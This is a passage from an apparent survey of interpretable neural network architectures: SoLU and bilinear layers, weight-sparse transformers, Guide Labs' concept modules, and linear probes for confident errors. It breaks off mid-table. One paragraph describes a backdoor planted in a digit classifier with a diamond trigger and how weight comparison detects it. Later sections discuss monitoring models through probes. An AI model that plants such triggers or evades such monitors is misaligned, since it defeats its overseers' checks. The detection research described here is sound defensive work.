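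A network can have more readable neurons without being less accurate. Jermyn, Schiefer and Hubinger (2022), in *Engineering Monosemanticity in Toy Models*, compressed 512 rarely active features into 64 numbers and trained small networks with 1,024 ReLU neurons to recover them. Networks trained at different learning rates reached the same loss with very different numbers of single-feature neurons. Those neurons had negative biases, which help suppress interference from other features. If a neuron's own feature contributes 1, other features add 0.4 and the bias is -0.5, the neuron outputs 0.9 when its feature is present and 0 when it is absent. Starting training with negative biases reliably produced more single-feature neurons.

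However, these networks had twice as many neurons as features, whereas a language model under superposition has more features than neurons. Adding neurons requires more computation, and Jermyn and colleagues' simple attempts to reduce it with sparsity made performance much worse. They also tried SoLU, but it behaved so differently that they stopped without clear results. Researchers still disagree about whether making neurons readable reduces performance in larger models. *Unboxing the Black Box* (2025), a survey, cites one study in which making neurons less specific improved performance and another that found the opposite relationship.

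### Stitching SoLU and GELU models together

SoLU and GELU models with similar losses may still carry different information internally. Brown, Godfrey and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity*, compared the two kinds of model by model stitching. They ran the early layers of one model, passed its residual stream through a linear map, and fed the result to the later layers of the other model. They trained only the map. The models had three or four layers and 9.4 or 13 million parameters.

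Brown and colleagues found that feeding a SoLU model's residual stream into a GELU model raised the loss more than the reverse at every layer they tried. They suspect that SoLU reduces the capacity of the hidden layers, so a GELU model's stream contains what the SoLU layers need, but a SoLU model's stream lacks some of what the GELU layers need. If so, the two designs differ in what they represent, even when their benchmark scores are close.

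The receiving layers could also explain the asymmetry. When Brown and colleagues stitched each model to itself, the SoLU model lost less performance than the GELU model, although a map that changes nothing would be perfect in both cases. SoLU layers may be less sensitive to errors in the map, or the map may be easier to train. Both mixed pairs did worse than the GELU model stitched to itself, so difficulty in training the map can't account for all of the loss. The experiment is good evidence that the representations differ but weaker evidence that GELU's contain more.

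### Bilinear layers: analysing weights instead of neurons

Another approach is to choose an MLP whose weights people can analyse directly, whatever its neurons respond to. In a ReLU layer, the input determines which neurons are active, so no fixed formula relates pairs of inputs to an output. Pearce, Dooms and colleagues (2024), in *Bilinear MLPs Enable Weight-Based Mechanistic Interpretability*, studied a design that avoids this problem. It is SwiGLU without the swish function, which leaves the product of two linear projections:

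$$g(x) = (Wx)\odot(Vx)$$

Let $w_a$ and $v_a$ be row $a$ of each matrix, written as column vectors. Neuron $a$ then computes

$$g(x)_a = (w_a^\top x)(v_a^\top x) = x^\top (w_a v_a^\top)\,x$$

The matrix $w_a v_a^\top$ lists how strongly each pair of inputs interacts in that neuron. Stacking these matrices for all neurons gives a tensor, a three-dimensional grid of numbers, with entries $B_{aij}=w_{ai}v_{aj}$. This tensor describes the layer completely.

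Now choose an output direction $u$, such as the direction that raises the score for one digit in an image classifier. If $P$ is the matrix that projects the neurons to the output, the layer's contribution along $u$ is $x^\top Qx$, where

$$Q=\sum_a (P^\top u)_a\, w_a v_a^\top$$

Both sides of $Q$ multiply the same $x$, so replacing $Q$ with the symmetric matrix $\tfrac12(Q+Q^\top)$ gives the same result. A symmetric matrix has perpendicular eigenvectors $r_i$ with real eigenvalues $\lambda_i$, and so

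$$x^\top Qx = \sum_i \lambda_i\,(r_i^\top x)^2$$

Each eigenvector is a pattern in the input, and its eigenvalue determines how much a match raises or lowers the output. The patterns don't interact, so researchers can examine them one at a time.

The simplest case is a neuron that multiplies two inputs. Its two eigenvectors lie along $(1,1)$ and $(1,-1)$, and the formula becomes

$$x_1x_2=\tfrac14(x_1+x_2)^2-\tfrac14(x_1-x_2)^2$$

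If only one input is 1, the two terms cancel. If both are 1, the first term gives 1 and the second gives 0, so the layer computes "and". The pair of opposite eigenvalues, $+\tfrac12$ and $-\tfrac12$, shows this without any test inputs.

### Strokes, negations and a backdoor

In a classifier for handwritten digits, the eigenvectors looked like parts of digits. The two strongest positive eigenvectors for the digit 5 matched its top stroke at different positions. When Pearce and colleagues trained the model again, the top eigenvectors had a cosine similarity of 0.8 to 0.9 with the earlier ones. Keeping only a handful of eigenvectors per digit lowered accuracy by 0.01%. In a model trained without added noise, the eigenvectors concentrated on a few pixels near the edge, a sign of overfitting. Pearce and colleagues used those pixels to design, without running the model, a pattern that made it misclassify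 digits.

Language models are harder to analyse this way because they have no short list of meaningful output directions. Pearce and colleagues trained sparse autoencoders, auxiliary networks that describe a model's activations as combinations of a few features from a large set. In a six-layer model trained on children's stories, one output feature became active on a negation such as "not" when other features were making negative words more likely, and it made positive words such as "good" more likely instead. Its matrix had two large eigenvalues, 0.62 and -0.66, so the layer roughly computed the "and" from the example above, applied to negation and negative sentiment. The two eigenvectors together predicted the feature's activation with a correlation of 0.66.

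Pearce and colleagues say they cherry-picked this circuit, but they also examined many features in models with up to 335 million parameters. For most of these features, two eigenvectors gave a correlation above 0.75. However, this result depends heavily on the autoencoder. Training an autoencoder 16 times as long raised the average correlation from 0.17 to 0.59, while its standard quality measures changed only slightly. The method also needs sample text to train the autoencoder, so it doesn't work from a language model's weights alone.

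The weights alone are enough to compare two bilinear networks. Nissen Gonzalez, Albuquerque and colleagues (2026), in *When Are Two Networks the Same?*, defined a similarity between networks $A$ and $B$ that is equivalent to

$$\mathrm{sim}(A,B)=\frac{\mathbb{E}[A(x)\cdot B(x)]}{\sqrt{\mathbb{E}\lVert A(x)\rVert^2\;\mathbb{E}\lVert B(x)\rVert^2}}$$

where $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over random inputs from a normal distribution. Bilinear networks compute polynomials, so this average has an exact formula in the weights and needs no samples. The similarity is 1 only if the networks compute the same function up to a positive factor, however differently they arrange their neurons.

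In one test, researchers trained a classifier of house numbers, then added a backdoor that made it label any image with a small black diamond as a 9. Comparisons on clean images did not reveal the change, but the new measure detected it and located it in the output for 9. The measure compares the network before and after the attack, so it wouldn't help someone who has only the altered network.

Depth limits these methods because each bilinear layer doubles the degree of the polynomial, so six MLPs in a row give degree 64. Nissen Gonzalez and colleagues avoid writing out the full tensor by working through one layer at a time. This makes comparing networks practical, but it doesn't produce a short description of what a deep network does.

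### The performance gap and Signed Quadratic Shrink

Bilinear layers perform slightly worse than SwiGLU. Pearce and colleagues trained six-layer models with about 30 million parameters on children's stories and got a loss of 1.337 with bilinear layers and 1.321 with SwiGLU. SwiGLU needed 6% less training data to reach the bilinear model's loss. But the bilinear layers ran faster, and with equal training time the losses were 1.337 for bilinear layers and 1.336 for SwiGLU.

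Further training can also convert a finished SwiGLU model into a bilinear one. Swish has the form $x\cdot\mathrm{sigmoid}(\beta x)$ with $\beta=1$, and at $\beta=0$ it becomes $x/2$, which is linear. Pearce and colleagues gradually lowered $\beta$ to 0 in the 1.1-billion-parameter TinyLlama over 120 million tokens of training. After another 280 million tokens, the model's loss was about 0.05 higher than that of a copy that kept SwiGLU, and the gap was still shrinking. For the tokens that start massive activations, SwiGLU is nearly bilinear even without conversion.

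Abohwo and Mosen (2025), in *Preserving Bilinear Weight Spectra with a Signed and Shrunk Quadratic Activation Function*, tried to close the gap with a milder function, Signed Quadratic Shrink (SQS). They apply it to one of the two projections before multiplying:

$$\sigma(x)=\frac{x-c\,\mathrm{sgn}(x)}{1+\lambda|x|},\qquad \lambda=0.5,\quad c=0.01$$

This is almost linear for small inputs, as in a bilinear layer, but levels off near 2 or -2 for large ones, which stops the product from growing quadratically. The table gives final losses on handwritten digits (MNIST), pictures of clothes (Fashion-MNIST) and children's stories (TinyStories).

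| | SwiGLU | Bilinear | SQS |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.073 | 0.143 | 0.083 |
| Fashion-MNIST | 0.361 | 0.567 | 0.389 |
| TinyStories | 1.904 | 1.907 | 1.902 |

SQS closes most of the gap on images. There was almost no gap on stories, and differences of 0.002 to 0.005 between small models are weak evidence about which function is better.

SQS also loses the main advantage of bilinear layers, because the eigenvectors no longer describe the layer exactly once a nonlinear function acts on one projection. Abohwo and Mosen found that the most important eigenvectors in SQS image classifiers had a cosine similarity of at least 0.95 with those of bilinear models. This supports the claim that the two learn similar patterns, but a direct test would measure how well the eigenvectors predict the layer's output, particularly for large inputs, where SQS departs most from a straight line.

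### Sine activations for modular addition

An activation function can also make a network simpler by supplying the operation the task requires. *Provable Benefits of Sinusoidal Activation for Modular Addition* (Huang and Li, 2025) proves that two neurons with sine activations are enough to add $m$ numbers modulo $p$.

One way to see this is to let each number $s$ contribute an angle $\omega s$, with $\omega=2\pi/p$. If the numbers sum to $S$, one neuron computes $\sin\omega S$ and the other, shifted by a quarter turn, computes $\cos\omega S$. The output weights combine them into a logit for each candidate answer $c$:

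$$\cos\omega c\,\cos\omega S+\sin\omega c\,\sin\omega S=\cos\omega(S-c)$$

This is the Clock's logit, but the network computes it without multiplying any inputs together, because it adds the angles before applying the sine.

A ReLU network without biases needs at least $(m-p)/(p+2)$ neurons to add $m$ numbers modulo $p$. This bound grows with the number of summands, not with the modulus. For $p=59$ and 1,000 summands, the minimum is 16 neurons. For two summands the bound is negative, so it doesn't constrain the networks that learned a Clock or a Pizza.

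Such a ReLU network also can't give correct answers for every input length. Doubling its input doubles all its logits and leaves the answer unchanged. With $p=59$, five 1s and ten 1s produce inputs that point in the same direction, so the network gives both the same answer, but the correct answers are 5 and 10. Biases would remove this particular obstacle because the logits would no longer scale with the input.

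Besides these limits on what the networks can express, Huang and Li found a difference in training. Sine networks generalized better than ReLU networks with the same architecture and training budget. On sequences far longer than those in training, the sine networks remained nearly perfect, while the ReLU networks fell to chance. Transformers with sine activations also learned from fewer examples than those with ReLU or GELU.

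Two neurons that represent the sine and cosine of the answer's angle would be very easy to read, but training may not produce them. With $p=59$ and one frequency, the correct logit exceeds its neighbours by only 0.006 before scaling, so a wider network could still benefit from combining several frequencies. Ordinary text also has no single periodic structure for a sine to match.

### Larger models and current practice

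Riggs (2026) made the largest direct comparison of bilinear layers and SwiGLU in *Tensor transformer variants are surprisingly performant*. Riggs trained four language models with about 500 million parameters on web text and compared how much data each needed to reach a loss of 3.0. Bilinear layers and SwiGLU needed practically the same amount. Also replacing softmax attention with the product of two linear attention patterns required about 4% more data and added 10% to the parameter count.

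Riggs estimates that the true performance of this attention is between 15% worse and 10% better than that of softmax. Smaller models did much worse with the new designs, which Riggs attributes to training settings that others had tuned for softmax attention at that size. The experiment measured only performance, not whether the larger models are easier to interpret.

Schug (2026), in *Sparsely gated tiny linear experts*, removed the activation function in a different way. Each MLP has a very large pool of linear neurons, and a small gating network picks eight of them for each token (in each of several parallel channels):

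$$y=\sum_{i\in\text{selected}} g_i\,w^{\text{out}}_i\,(w^{\text{in}}_i\cdot z)$$

Here $z$ is the normalized input and $g_i$ is the gating weight. After the gating network's selection, the layer only multiplies the token by a matrix, so all the nonlinearity comes from the selection.

Schug compared this layer with standard ones in models with up to 4 billion parameters, giving each design the same amount of computation. The layer matched or beat SwiGLU at every compute budget. In a model with 1.2 billion parameters, it reached a perplexity of 18.2. Adding a swish function to its neurons made them less readable and the model less accurate, raising perplexity to 20.6. All the models were trained with very little computation by commercial standards, so the advantage might not last in longer training.

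Schug tested readability only in a four-layer model trained on children's stories. The set of selected neurons identifies the matrix that processes a token, so Schug could look up other tokens that the model processed similarly. Names clustered near pronouns, and the nearest neighbours of "dog" included other animals. This helps an observer guess what a matrix is for, but it doesn't show why the gating network selects particular neurons.

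No developer of a leading model has announced an activation function chosen for readability. SwiGLU is the usual choice in leading open models, and *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026) describes SoLU transformers as uncommon. There is also little work on bilinear layers. *Tensor Methods for Language Models* (2026) counts three substantive uses of tensors for interpretability, including the bilinear MLP. In their survey, Barez and colleagues group intentionally interpretable designs mostly by whether they make features, weights or attention sparse.

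Cost is one likely reason. Elhage and colleagues pointed out in 2022 that if a readable design performed worse, companies would have to spend millions of dollars more on training to get an equivalent model. Bilinear layers now seem to add little or nothing to training costs at 500 million parameters, so cost is a weaker objection to them than it was to plain SoLU. But no one has shown that their weights help people understand a large model.

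## Weight sparsity and concept modules: models built to be readable

Activation functions such as SoLU and bilinear MLPs change one formula and let training arrange the rest of the network. Two recent projects constrain the model much more. Researchers at OpenAI forced almost all of a transformer's weights to zero, so that few connections remain to trace. The company Guide Labs built a model that expresses each prediction as a sum of contributions from concepts, many of which have names. Both groups also measured how much these constraints reduced capability.

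### Training with almost all weights at zero

In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) trained small transformers on Python code. After every update, they set all but the largest weights in each matrix, by absolute value, to zero. They gradually reduced the share of nonzero weights, usually over the first half of training, to about one in 1,000 in the sparsest models. A zeroed weight still receives updates, so it can return if it grows larger than one of the kept weights.

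In an ordinary model, every neuron is connected to every channel of the residual stream, so spreading a feature over hundreds of channels needs no extra connections. A sparse model lets each neuron read from or write to only a few channels, so spreading a feature uses up more of its limited nonzero weights. Sparsity also ties the computation to individual neurons and channels, because rotating the vectors would make most of the zero weights nonzero.

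Gao and colleagues made several other choices that favour readability. They kept only about one in four activations nonzero and used small, 16-dimensional attention heads. Some models have a learned sink logit, which made attention circuits cleaner with little effect on the loss. Most have no positional encoding, which also had little effect on the loss. A table that predicts the next token from the current one alone stays dense, so that the sparse weights don't have to memorize common token pairs.

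### Finding the smallest circuit

To measure readability, Gao and colleagues wrote 20 simple tasks in which the model chooses between two possible next tokens. One task is to close a string with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. For each task, they searched for the smallest part of the network that could still do it.

They divided the network into nodes, each of which is one neuron, one attention channel, or one point where a block reads or writes a residual channel. An edge is a nonzero weight between two nodes. The search gives each node $i$ a switch $m_i$, which is 1 if the node stays and 0 if it goes, and minimizes

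$$\text{task loss}(m)+\lambda\sum_i m_i$$

where $\lambda$ sets the penalty for each node kept. A removed node keeps a constant value, its average over the training data. Because a switch that jumps from 0 to 1 has no useful gradient, the search adjusts a continuous number behind each switch and uses a smooth approximation of the jump to compute gradients. The usual target was a task loss of 0.15, which corresponds to a probability of about 86% for the right token.

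At any given task loss, the sparse model's circuits had about one-sixteenth as many edges as those of a dense model with a similar loss on its training text. When Gao and colleagues removed a circuit's nodes and left the rest of the network intact, performance on the task collapsed. The circuits are therefore sufficient and necessary for the tasks.

Part of the 16-fold difference arises because the measure counts edges. If ten nodes feed into ten others, a dense model has 100 edges between them, while a sparse model with the same nodes might have 15. The extra edges do make the circuit harder to understand, but the ratio doesn't show that the dense model uses 16 times as many features.

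Setting the removed nodes to their averages is also a fairly lenient test. A stricter one, causal scrubbing, gives them values from other inputs and swaps any values that the explanation treats as equivalent. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that their circuits don't fully pass it.

### Closing a string, step by step

The circuit for closing strings has 12 nodes and 9 edges. It works on text such as `print("hello`, where the tokenizer treats the bracket and the opening quotation mark as one token.

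1. The first MLP computes two numbers at the opening token. One is positive for either kind of quotation mark, so it marks where the string began. The other is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one.
2. A later attention head uses the first number as its key and the second as its value.
3. At the end of the string, the head's query is a positive constant, so the head attends to the opening token.
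4. The head copies the value from there. A positive result raises the logit for a closing double mark, and a negative result raises the logit for a single one.

If the opening token gets 97% of the attention and has a value of +1 or -1, and the other tokens have a value of 0, the head outputs +0.97 or -0.97, which is enough to tell the two cases apart.

The two MLP neurons and the head's key and value channels have 41 edges to the rest of the network, and this circuit uses nine of them. Gao and colleagues are therefore optimistic that someone could find the circuit without knowing the task in advance. But not all of its nodes have a single meaning across the whole training set, so some of the other 32 edges probably serve other purposes.

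Another circuit tracks whether a variable is a set or a string. In `current = set()`, one head copies the variable's name to the token `set()`. When `current` appears again, a later head matches the name and retrieves the type. Arora and colleagues found the same two-stage mechanism, with the association stored at the value, in ordinary transformers doing associative recall. Weight sparsity can therefore make a model readable without producing an unusual algorithm.

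### A circuit that predicts its own failures

The model must close a nested list with two brackets and a flat list with one. One head attends almost evenly to all earlier tokens and averages a signal that marks opening brackets. A second head uses this average as its query. If the average is high, the second head's attention scores exceed the learned sink logit and it writes "nested" into the residual stream. Otherwise, its attention goes to the sink and it writes almost nothing.

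An average is a poor way to count because it depends on the length of the text. Two opening brackets among 20 tokens give the same average as one among 10. Gao and colleagues predicted that the model would treat a long nested list as flat, and would treat a flat list as nested if an earlier comment contained an unmatched bracket. Both predictions were correct. Lengthening a nested list also caused dense models of similar ability to treat it as flat.

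This is the most convincing evidence that the explanation of the circuit is correct, since a wrong one would be unlikely to predict such specific errors. The result for dense models suggests that they also rely on an average, though other mechanisms could fail on long lists too.

The bracket circuit is harder to isolate than the one for strings. Its six main channels have 283 edges to the rest of the network, and the parts Gao and colleagues left out of their description have another 1,217. They explained three circuits, chosen because they looked simple, and spent about a day of work on each.

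### Width, sparsity and compute

At a fixed total size, removing more weights made the circuits smaller but the model worse. Making the model wider while keeping the number of nonzero weights constant improved both. The wider model can arrange the same number of connections in more ways, so it can represent everything the narrower one can, and each neuron has fewer connections to trace.

More training, by contrast, lowered the loss but generally made the circuits larger. As another measure of readability, Gao and colleagues tested whether they could replace each node's activation with an on-off value, which would be easier to describe. This worked better in models with more nonzero weights, even though those models have larger circuits.

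Gao and colleagues estimate that sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much compute as dense models of comparable capability, both to train and to run. Much of this difference comes from hardware. An Nvidia H100 chip can do about 989 trillion operations per second when it multiplies solid blocks of numbers, but scattered nonzero weights don't fit into solid blocks, and the chip's other circuits can do only about 60 trillion. During training, the optimizer also has to compute updates for all the zeroed weights to determine which ones should return.

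Better software could reduce the gap, but Gao and colleagues argue that scattered weights can never be as efficient as dense ones, even on chips designed for sparsity. They also found it hard to keep models readable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights.

### Bridges to dense models

Because dense models take much less compute, Gao and colleagues also tried using a sparse model to explain an existing dense one. They trained the sparse model alongside the dense one, with a bridge before every attention block and MLP. Each bridge has an encoder that translates the dense model's activations into the sparse model's, and a decoder that translates them back.

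Besides matching activations, the researchers trained the sparse model and the bridges so that hybrids of the two models gave the dense model's predictions. One hybrid runs the dense model up to some layer, passes its activations through a bridge, and finishes the computation in the sparse model. The other starts in the sparse model and finishes in the dense one. This resembles the stitching of SoLU and GELU models, except that here the sparse model is trained to fit the dense one.

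In a test with four-layer models, Gao and colleagues changed the sparse model's channel for the type of quotation mark from "double" to "single". The bridge translated this change into the dense model's activations, and the dense model became much more likely to close the string with a single mark. A second edit, meant to make the model treat `return True` like `while True`, raised the probability of a colon, though less steeply.

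These two hand-picked edits show that the bridge can find directions that affect the dense model's output, but the dense model may still compute its answer with a different circuit. For example, it could represent the type of quotation mark in the same place and use it differently. Gao and colleagues call the results preliminary. They suggest training bridged models only on narrow but important behaviour, such as deception or refusal. This would take fewer resources than explaining everything a large model does.

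### Can single weights be explained?

A circuit shows what a weight does for one task, but the same weight may do something else elsewhere. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim, 2026) therefore tests whether a short description of a weight can predict when it matters across ordinary text.

They set one MLP weight to zero and recorded where the model's predictions changed most. A language model then read those passages and wrote up to 100 candidate rules as small Python functions, such as "the current token is a number between 200 and 299". To test a rule $f$, they removed the weight everywhere except where the rule applies and calculated

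$$\text{recovery}(f)=1-\frac{L_f-L_0}{L_{\text{removed}}-L_0}$$

Here $L_0$ is the normal loss, $L_{\text{removed}}$ is the loss without the weight, and $L_f$ is the loss with the weight restored only where the rule applies. A weight passed if restoring it where its best rule applied reversed at least 75% of the increase in loss, and restoring it everywhere else reversed at most 25%. The rule also had to apply to no more than half of all positions, since a rule that always applies would reverse the whole increase without explaining what the weight does.

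The table gives the percentage of nonzero weights that passed. The strictest test required a weight's average score over ten new pieces of text to reliably exceed the threshold.

| Model | Same text | New text | Ten new texts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gao and colleagues' sparse model (code) | 37.3 | 35.3 | 15.0 |
| Sparse model (stories) | 21.4 | 17.2 | 9.6 |
| Dense model (stories) | 13.2 | 9.0 | 1.5 |
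| Pythia-70M (dense, mixed text) | 12.0 | 5.0 | 0.4 |

The two story models, which another researcher trained, give the fairest comparison because they share an architecture and training data. On the strictest test, sparsity raised the rate from 1.5% to 9.6%. The difference between the code model and Pythia is larger, but code may be easier to describe with short rules.

The dense models had very few weights with a large effect, so they may have done worse partly because they spread their work over so many weights that each had too small an effect to measure. But the sparse models also did better when Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim compared weights with effects of similar size.

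The absolute pass rates are still low. At least 85% of the nonzero weights failed the strictest test, and only about a quarter of even the sparse models' most influential weights passed. A passing rule also describes when a weight matters but not what it contributes. The results on the original text call for caution too, because 12% of the weights in Pythia, a dense model, seemed to have an explanation there, but almost none of those explanations held up.

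### Predictions as sums of concepts

Guide Labs leaves the weights dense and adds a concept module between the last transformer layer and the output layer. Its largest model, Steerling-8B, has 8 billion parameters and fills in masked tokens within blocks of 64 instead of always predicting the next one. According to Guide Labs' *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, the module splits the final vector $h$ into three parts:

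$$h=\underbrace{\sum_i k_iK_i}_{\text{named concepts}}+\underbrace{\sum_j u_jU_j}_{\text{unnamed concepts}}+\underbrace{\varepsilon}_{\text{residual}}$$

Each concept has a learned vector, $K_i$ or $U_j$, and an activation between 0 and 1. The residual $\varepsilon$ is whatever the concepts don't capture. The output layer is linear, so each token's logit is the sum of the contributions from each concept and the residual. For example, if the vector for "Investing and Capital Markets" adds 4 to the logit for "stock" at an activation of 1, it adds 2 at an activation of 0.5.

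The names come from a library of 33,732 concepts that Guide Labs extracted from millions of documents. A separate model labelled more than a trillion tokens of training text with these concepts, in chunks. A label shows that a concept occurs somewhere in a chunk, but not at which token, so training uses the probability that the concept appears at least once:

$$P_i=1-\prod_{t\in\text{chunk}}(1-k_{i,t})$$

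Steerling-8B also learns 101,196 unnamed concepts. Extra loss terms push these concepts to reconstruct what the named ones miss and to avoid duplicating them.

The module explains only the last step of the computation. It shows that a concept raised the logit for a word, but not how the 32 layers before it made the concept active. Guide Labs accepts this limit and doesn't claim that people can understand the whole model.

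### The residual path

Because the residual is defined as the remainder, the three parts always add up to $h$, so in normal use the output layer receives the same vector it would have received without the module. The parts would also add up to $h$ if the concept vectors were random, so the sum is no evidence that the concepts are named correctly. Any real constraint has to come from training, which randomly drops part of the residual and penalizes wrong concept activations.

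The survey *Towards Intrinsic Interpretability of Large Language Models* (Gao, Meng and colleagues, 2026) describes such side channels as giving up some of the link between explanation and computation to gain capability. When Guide Labs removed the residual from a model of about 1.5 billion parameters, accuracy on HellaSwag, which tests whether a model can choose the right ending for a text, fell from about 36% to 31%. Guessing would get 25%, so the model lost almost half of its advantage over chance. Its validation loss also ended well above that of the model with the residual.

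An earlier post by the company's researchers, *Scaling Interpretable Language Models to 8 Billion Parameters* (Ismail, Nguyen and Adebayo, 2025), gave the formula without a residual and called interpretability a "fixed tax". The later results show that the tax is small only when the model can bypass the concepts.

How much does Steerling-8B use that way round? Guide Labs reports that concepts supply 87.6% of the output, measured as

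$$\frac{|\text{named}|+|\text{unnamed}|}{|\text{named}|+|\text{unnamed}|+|\text{residual}|}$$

where each term is a contribution to a logit. This figure includes concepts that nobody has named. It can also look high when contributions cancel. If named concepts add 10, unnamed ones subtract 9 and the residual adds 1, the measure is 95%, but the residual provides half of the final logit of 2.

Information can leak through the named concepts as well. Guide Labs gives the example of a "sports" concept that also encodes gender, so its name would be incomplete even though its contribution to the output would be exact. As a check on the names, another language model rated how well each one matches the tokens its concept promotes, and Steerling-8B averaged 3.77 out of 5.

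Guide Labs also says that the module avoids superposition by construction, because every concept has its own vector. But Steerling-8B has 134,928 concept vectors in a 4,096-dimensional space, so most of them must overlap with others. Superposition therefore remains, though having a list of the directions makes it easier to handle.

### Is the overhead small and fixed?

Guide Labs trained models with and without the module, using both ordinary next-word prediction and Steerling's masked prediction. It reports a small, fixed overhead across three orders of magnitude of compute, but the direct comparisons cover only about a factor of ten. Models without the module used between $6\times10^{18}$ and $10^{20}$ operations, and models with it used between $10^{19}$ and $3\times10^{20}$. The full range includes Steerling-8B, which used $7.6\times10^{22}$ operations and has no matched version without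 the module.

The gap also varies in the fitted curves. For next-word models, loss falls in proportion to $C^{-0.060}$ without the module and $C^{-0.070}$ with it, where $C$ is compute, so each tenfold increase in compute lowers the loss by about 2% more with the module. This favours Guide Labs' design, but the trend can't continue for long. Another fit implies that, with unlimited compute, the loss would approach 1.86 nats without the module and 1.19 with it. A constraint meant for readability is unlikely to improve predictions that much. More likely, as Guide Labs suggests, the large concept library holds back the smallest models, which exaggerates the later improvement.

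The same kind of fit predicted a loss of 2.61 for Steerling-8B, and the actual loss was 2.72. That is close for such a long extrapolation, but the error of 0.11 is twice the gap that Pearce and colleagues measured after converting TinyLlama to bilinear layers. An error that large could easily mask a modest performance penalty at 8 billion parameters.

Comparisons with other developers' models can't settle the question, because those models used more compute and differ in data and design. Steerling-8B averaged 51.6 on seven benchmarks, ahead of LLaMA2 7B (48.2) but behind LLaMA3 8B (60.0) and OLMo 2 7B (67.3). A better test would be to train a second Steerling-8B on the same text without the module.

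The concept module makes up about 89% of the parameters in a model with a 10-million-parameter backbone but only 4% in Steerling-8B, and its share would keep shrinking in larger models with the same concept library. But Guide Labs wants to expand the library to millions of concepts. Each named concept needs two vectors of 4,096 numbers, so a million named concepts would add about 8 billion parameters, as many as Steerling-8B has now.

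### Steering and outside tests

All these measurements come from the developer, and no outside group seems to have published a test of Steerling-8B. In a forum discussion of *Steerling-8B*, one commenter worried that training a model to score well on a measure of interpretability could make it look interpretable even if the labelled concepts don't affect its decisions.

Guide Labs' steering experiments come closest to testing this. Guide Labs added a concept's vector to the model's hidden states and asked another language model to rate how clearly the resulting text expressed the concept and how well it read. After the main training run, steering scored 1.02 out of 2 on the two ratings combined, while asking for the concept in the prompt scored 1.16. About a third of the concepts never became active, however strong the steering.

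Further training, including short phases that taught the model to respond to such pushes, raised the steering score to 1.15. This makes the concepts more useful as controls, but the higher score is weaker evidence about the model's ordinary behaviour, because a model can learn to respond to an added vector without relying on that vector otherwise. An outside group could test whether the model ordinarily relies on the concepts by removing the top-ranked ones from ordinary predictions, without letting the residual compensate, and checking whether the meaning of the text changes as their names suggest.

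Guide Labs also found, in *Interpretability Has Scaling Laws* (2026), that its measures of interpretability improve with scale. Larger models detected the labelled concepts more accurately and separated them better from the unnamed ones, while more training data brought each concept's vector closer to the meaning of its name. In weight-sparse models, however, more training data generally made circuits larger. These results are compatible because Guide Labs measured how well a model learns an interface it was trained to provide, while circuit size measures how many connections a model uses to do a task.

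### Prototypes and separate streams

Other designs put the readable part inside the transformer's layers. *Prototype Transformer* (Yordanov, Forasassi and colleagues, 2026) replaces attention with learned vectors called prototypes. Each prototype gathers information from the text over its own time scale and passes it on. Some came to represent nameable concepts, such as "woman", without labels. Yordanov and colleagues report that the design scales well compared with baselines and performs well on GLUE, a set of language-understanding tests. The compute it needs grows in proportion to the length of the text, whereas ordinary attention's grows with the square of the length, so the design might save compute on long texts.

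*The Dual-Stream Transformer* (2026) keeps attention but divides the residual stream in two. Attention writes only to one stream and the MLPs write only to the other, so an observer can see which kind of block supplied each part of a vector. In the default version, both kinds of block read the two streams combined, so the split alone restricts the computation very little. Stricter versions add further constraints. One option limits how much the attention heads mix their information, and the strictest version freezes the token stream at the original word embeddings. A single-stream version of the same model serves as the baseline for measuring how much each restriction hurts performance.

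### Four kinds of cost

Papers on readable models often speak of one "cost of interpretability", but a design can be expensive in one respect and cheap in another.

Whether these models have higher loss than ordinary models of the same size depends on which parameters are counted. A weight-sparse model does worse than a dense model with the same total number of parameters, including zeros. If only nonzero weights are counted, the sparse model can do better, because spreading the same number of connections over a wider network lowered the loss. For concept modules, counting the module's own parameters changes the comparison a great deal in small models and very little at 8 billion parameters.

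Training compute is the main obstacle for weight sparsity. Pretraining Steerling-8B took about 161,000 GPU-hours. If Gao and colleagues' estimate held at that scale, a weight-sparse model of similar ability would need 16 million to 161 million GPU-hours. Concept modules add little compute to the training run itself, but someone first has to build the concept library and label the text, and Guide Labs' compute figures don't include that work.

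Slower inference matters more for a model with many users, since the developer pays for it with every token. Weight-sparse models are as inefficient to run as they are to train. At Steerling-8B's size, a concept module adds only a few percent to the computation per token. Bridges would avoid the slowdown, because the dense model could keep serving users while researchers study the sparse one.

The limited scale of these experiments leaves open whether larger models would perform worse. Weight-sparse models have stayed small partly because they are expensive to train. Gao and colleagues hope to build readable models as capable as GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020, and to look for the same circuits in newer dense models.

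## Layer and head counts and the detection of confident errors

Weight-sparse models and concept modules are designed to be readable, but ordinary models also vary in how much an observer can read from them. Such readings can be used to catch mistakes. A language model's output probabilities can help identify some mistakes, since a top choice with a probability of only 30% is often wrong, but they don't help when the model is confident and wrong. In a paper from April 2026, Carmichael asked whether a linear probe on the model's activations can detect these confident errors, and concluded that it depends on the architecture, particularly the number of layers and attention heads.

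### Removing what the output already shows

Suppose a model gives its top choice a probability of 90% at two different tokens. If the choice is right, the loss is $-\ln 0.9 \approx 0.11$. If it is wrong, the right token had a probability of at most 10%, so the loss is at least 2.3. The model was equally confident both times, so a monitor that sees only its confidence can't tell the two apart. Carmichael measured whether a probe can:

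1. Record the loss at each token of Wikipedia text, along with the activations in one layer.
2. Fit a linear formula that predicts the loss from the model's confidence (the probability of its top choice) and the activation norm (the length of the activation vector).
3. Train a linear probe to predict whether the actual loss is higher than the formula predicts.
4. On other text, calculate the correlation between the probe's score and the loss, controlling for confidence and norm.
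5. Also control for the output of a small network trained on the final layer, which could pick up any warning that is still present just before the output.

With a single control, the correlation in step 4 is

$$\rho_{s\ell\cdot c}=\frac{\rho_{s\ell}-\rho_{sc}\,\rho_{\ell c}}{\sqrt{(1-\rho_{sc}^2)(1-\rho_{\ell c}^2)}}$$

where $s$ is the probe's score, $\ell$ the loss and $c$ the confidence. If the probe and the loss have a correlation of 0.5, and each has a correlation of -0.6 with confidence, the result is 0.22. If each has a correlation of -0.7 with confidence, it is only 0.02, because the probe is then mostly reading confidence. Carmichael calls what remains after step 4 observability.

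| Controls | GPT-2 (124M) | Qwen 2.5 7B | Pythia-410M |
|---|---|---|---|
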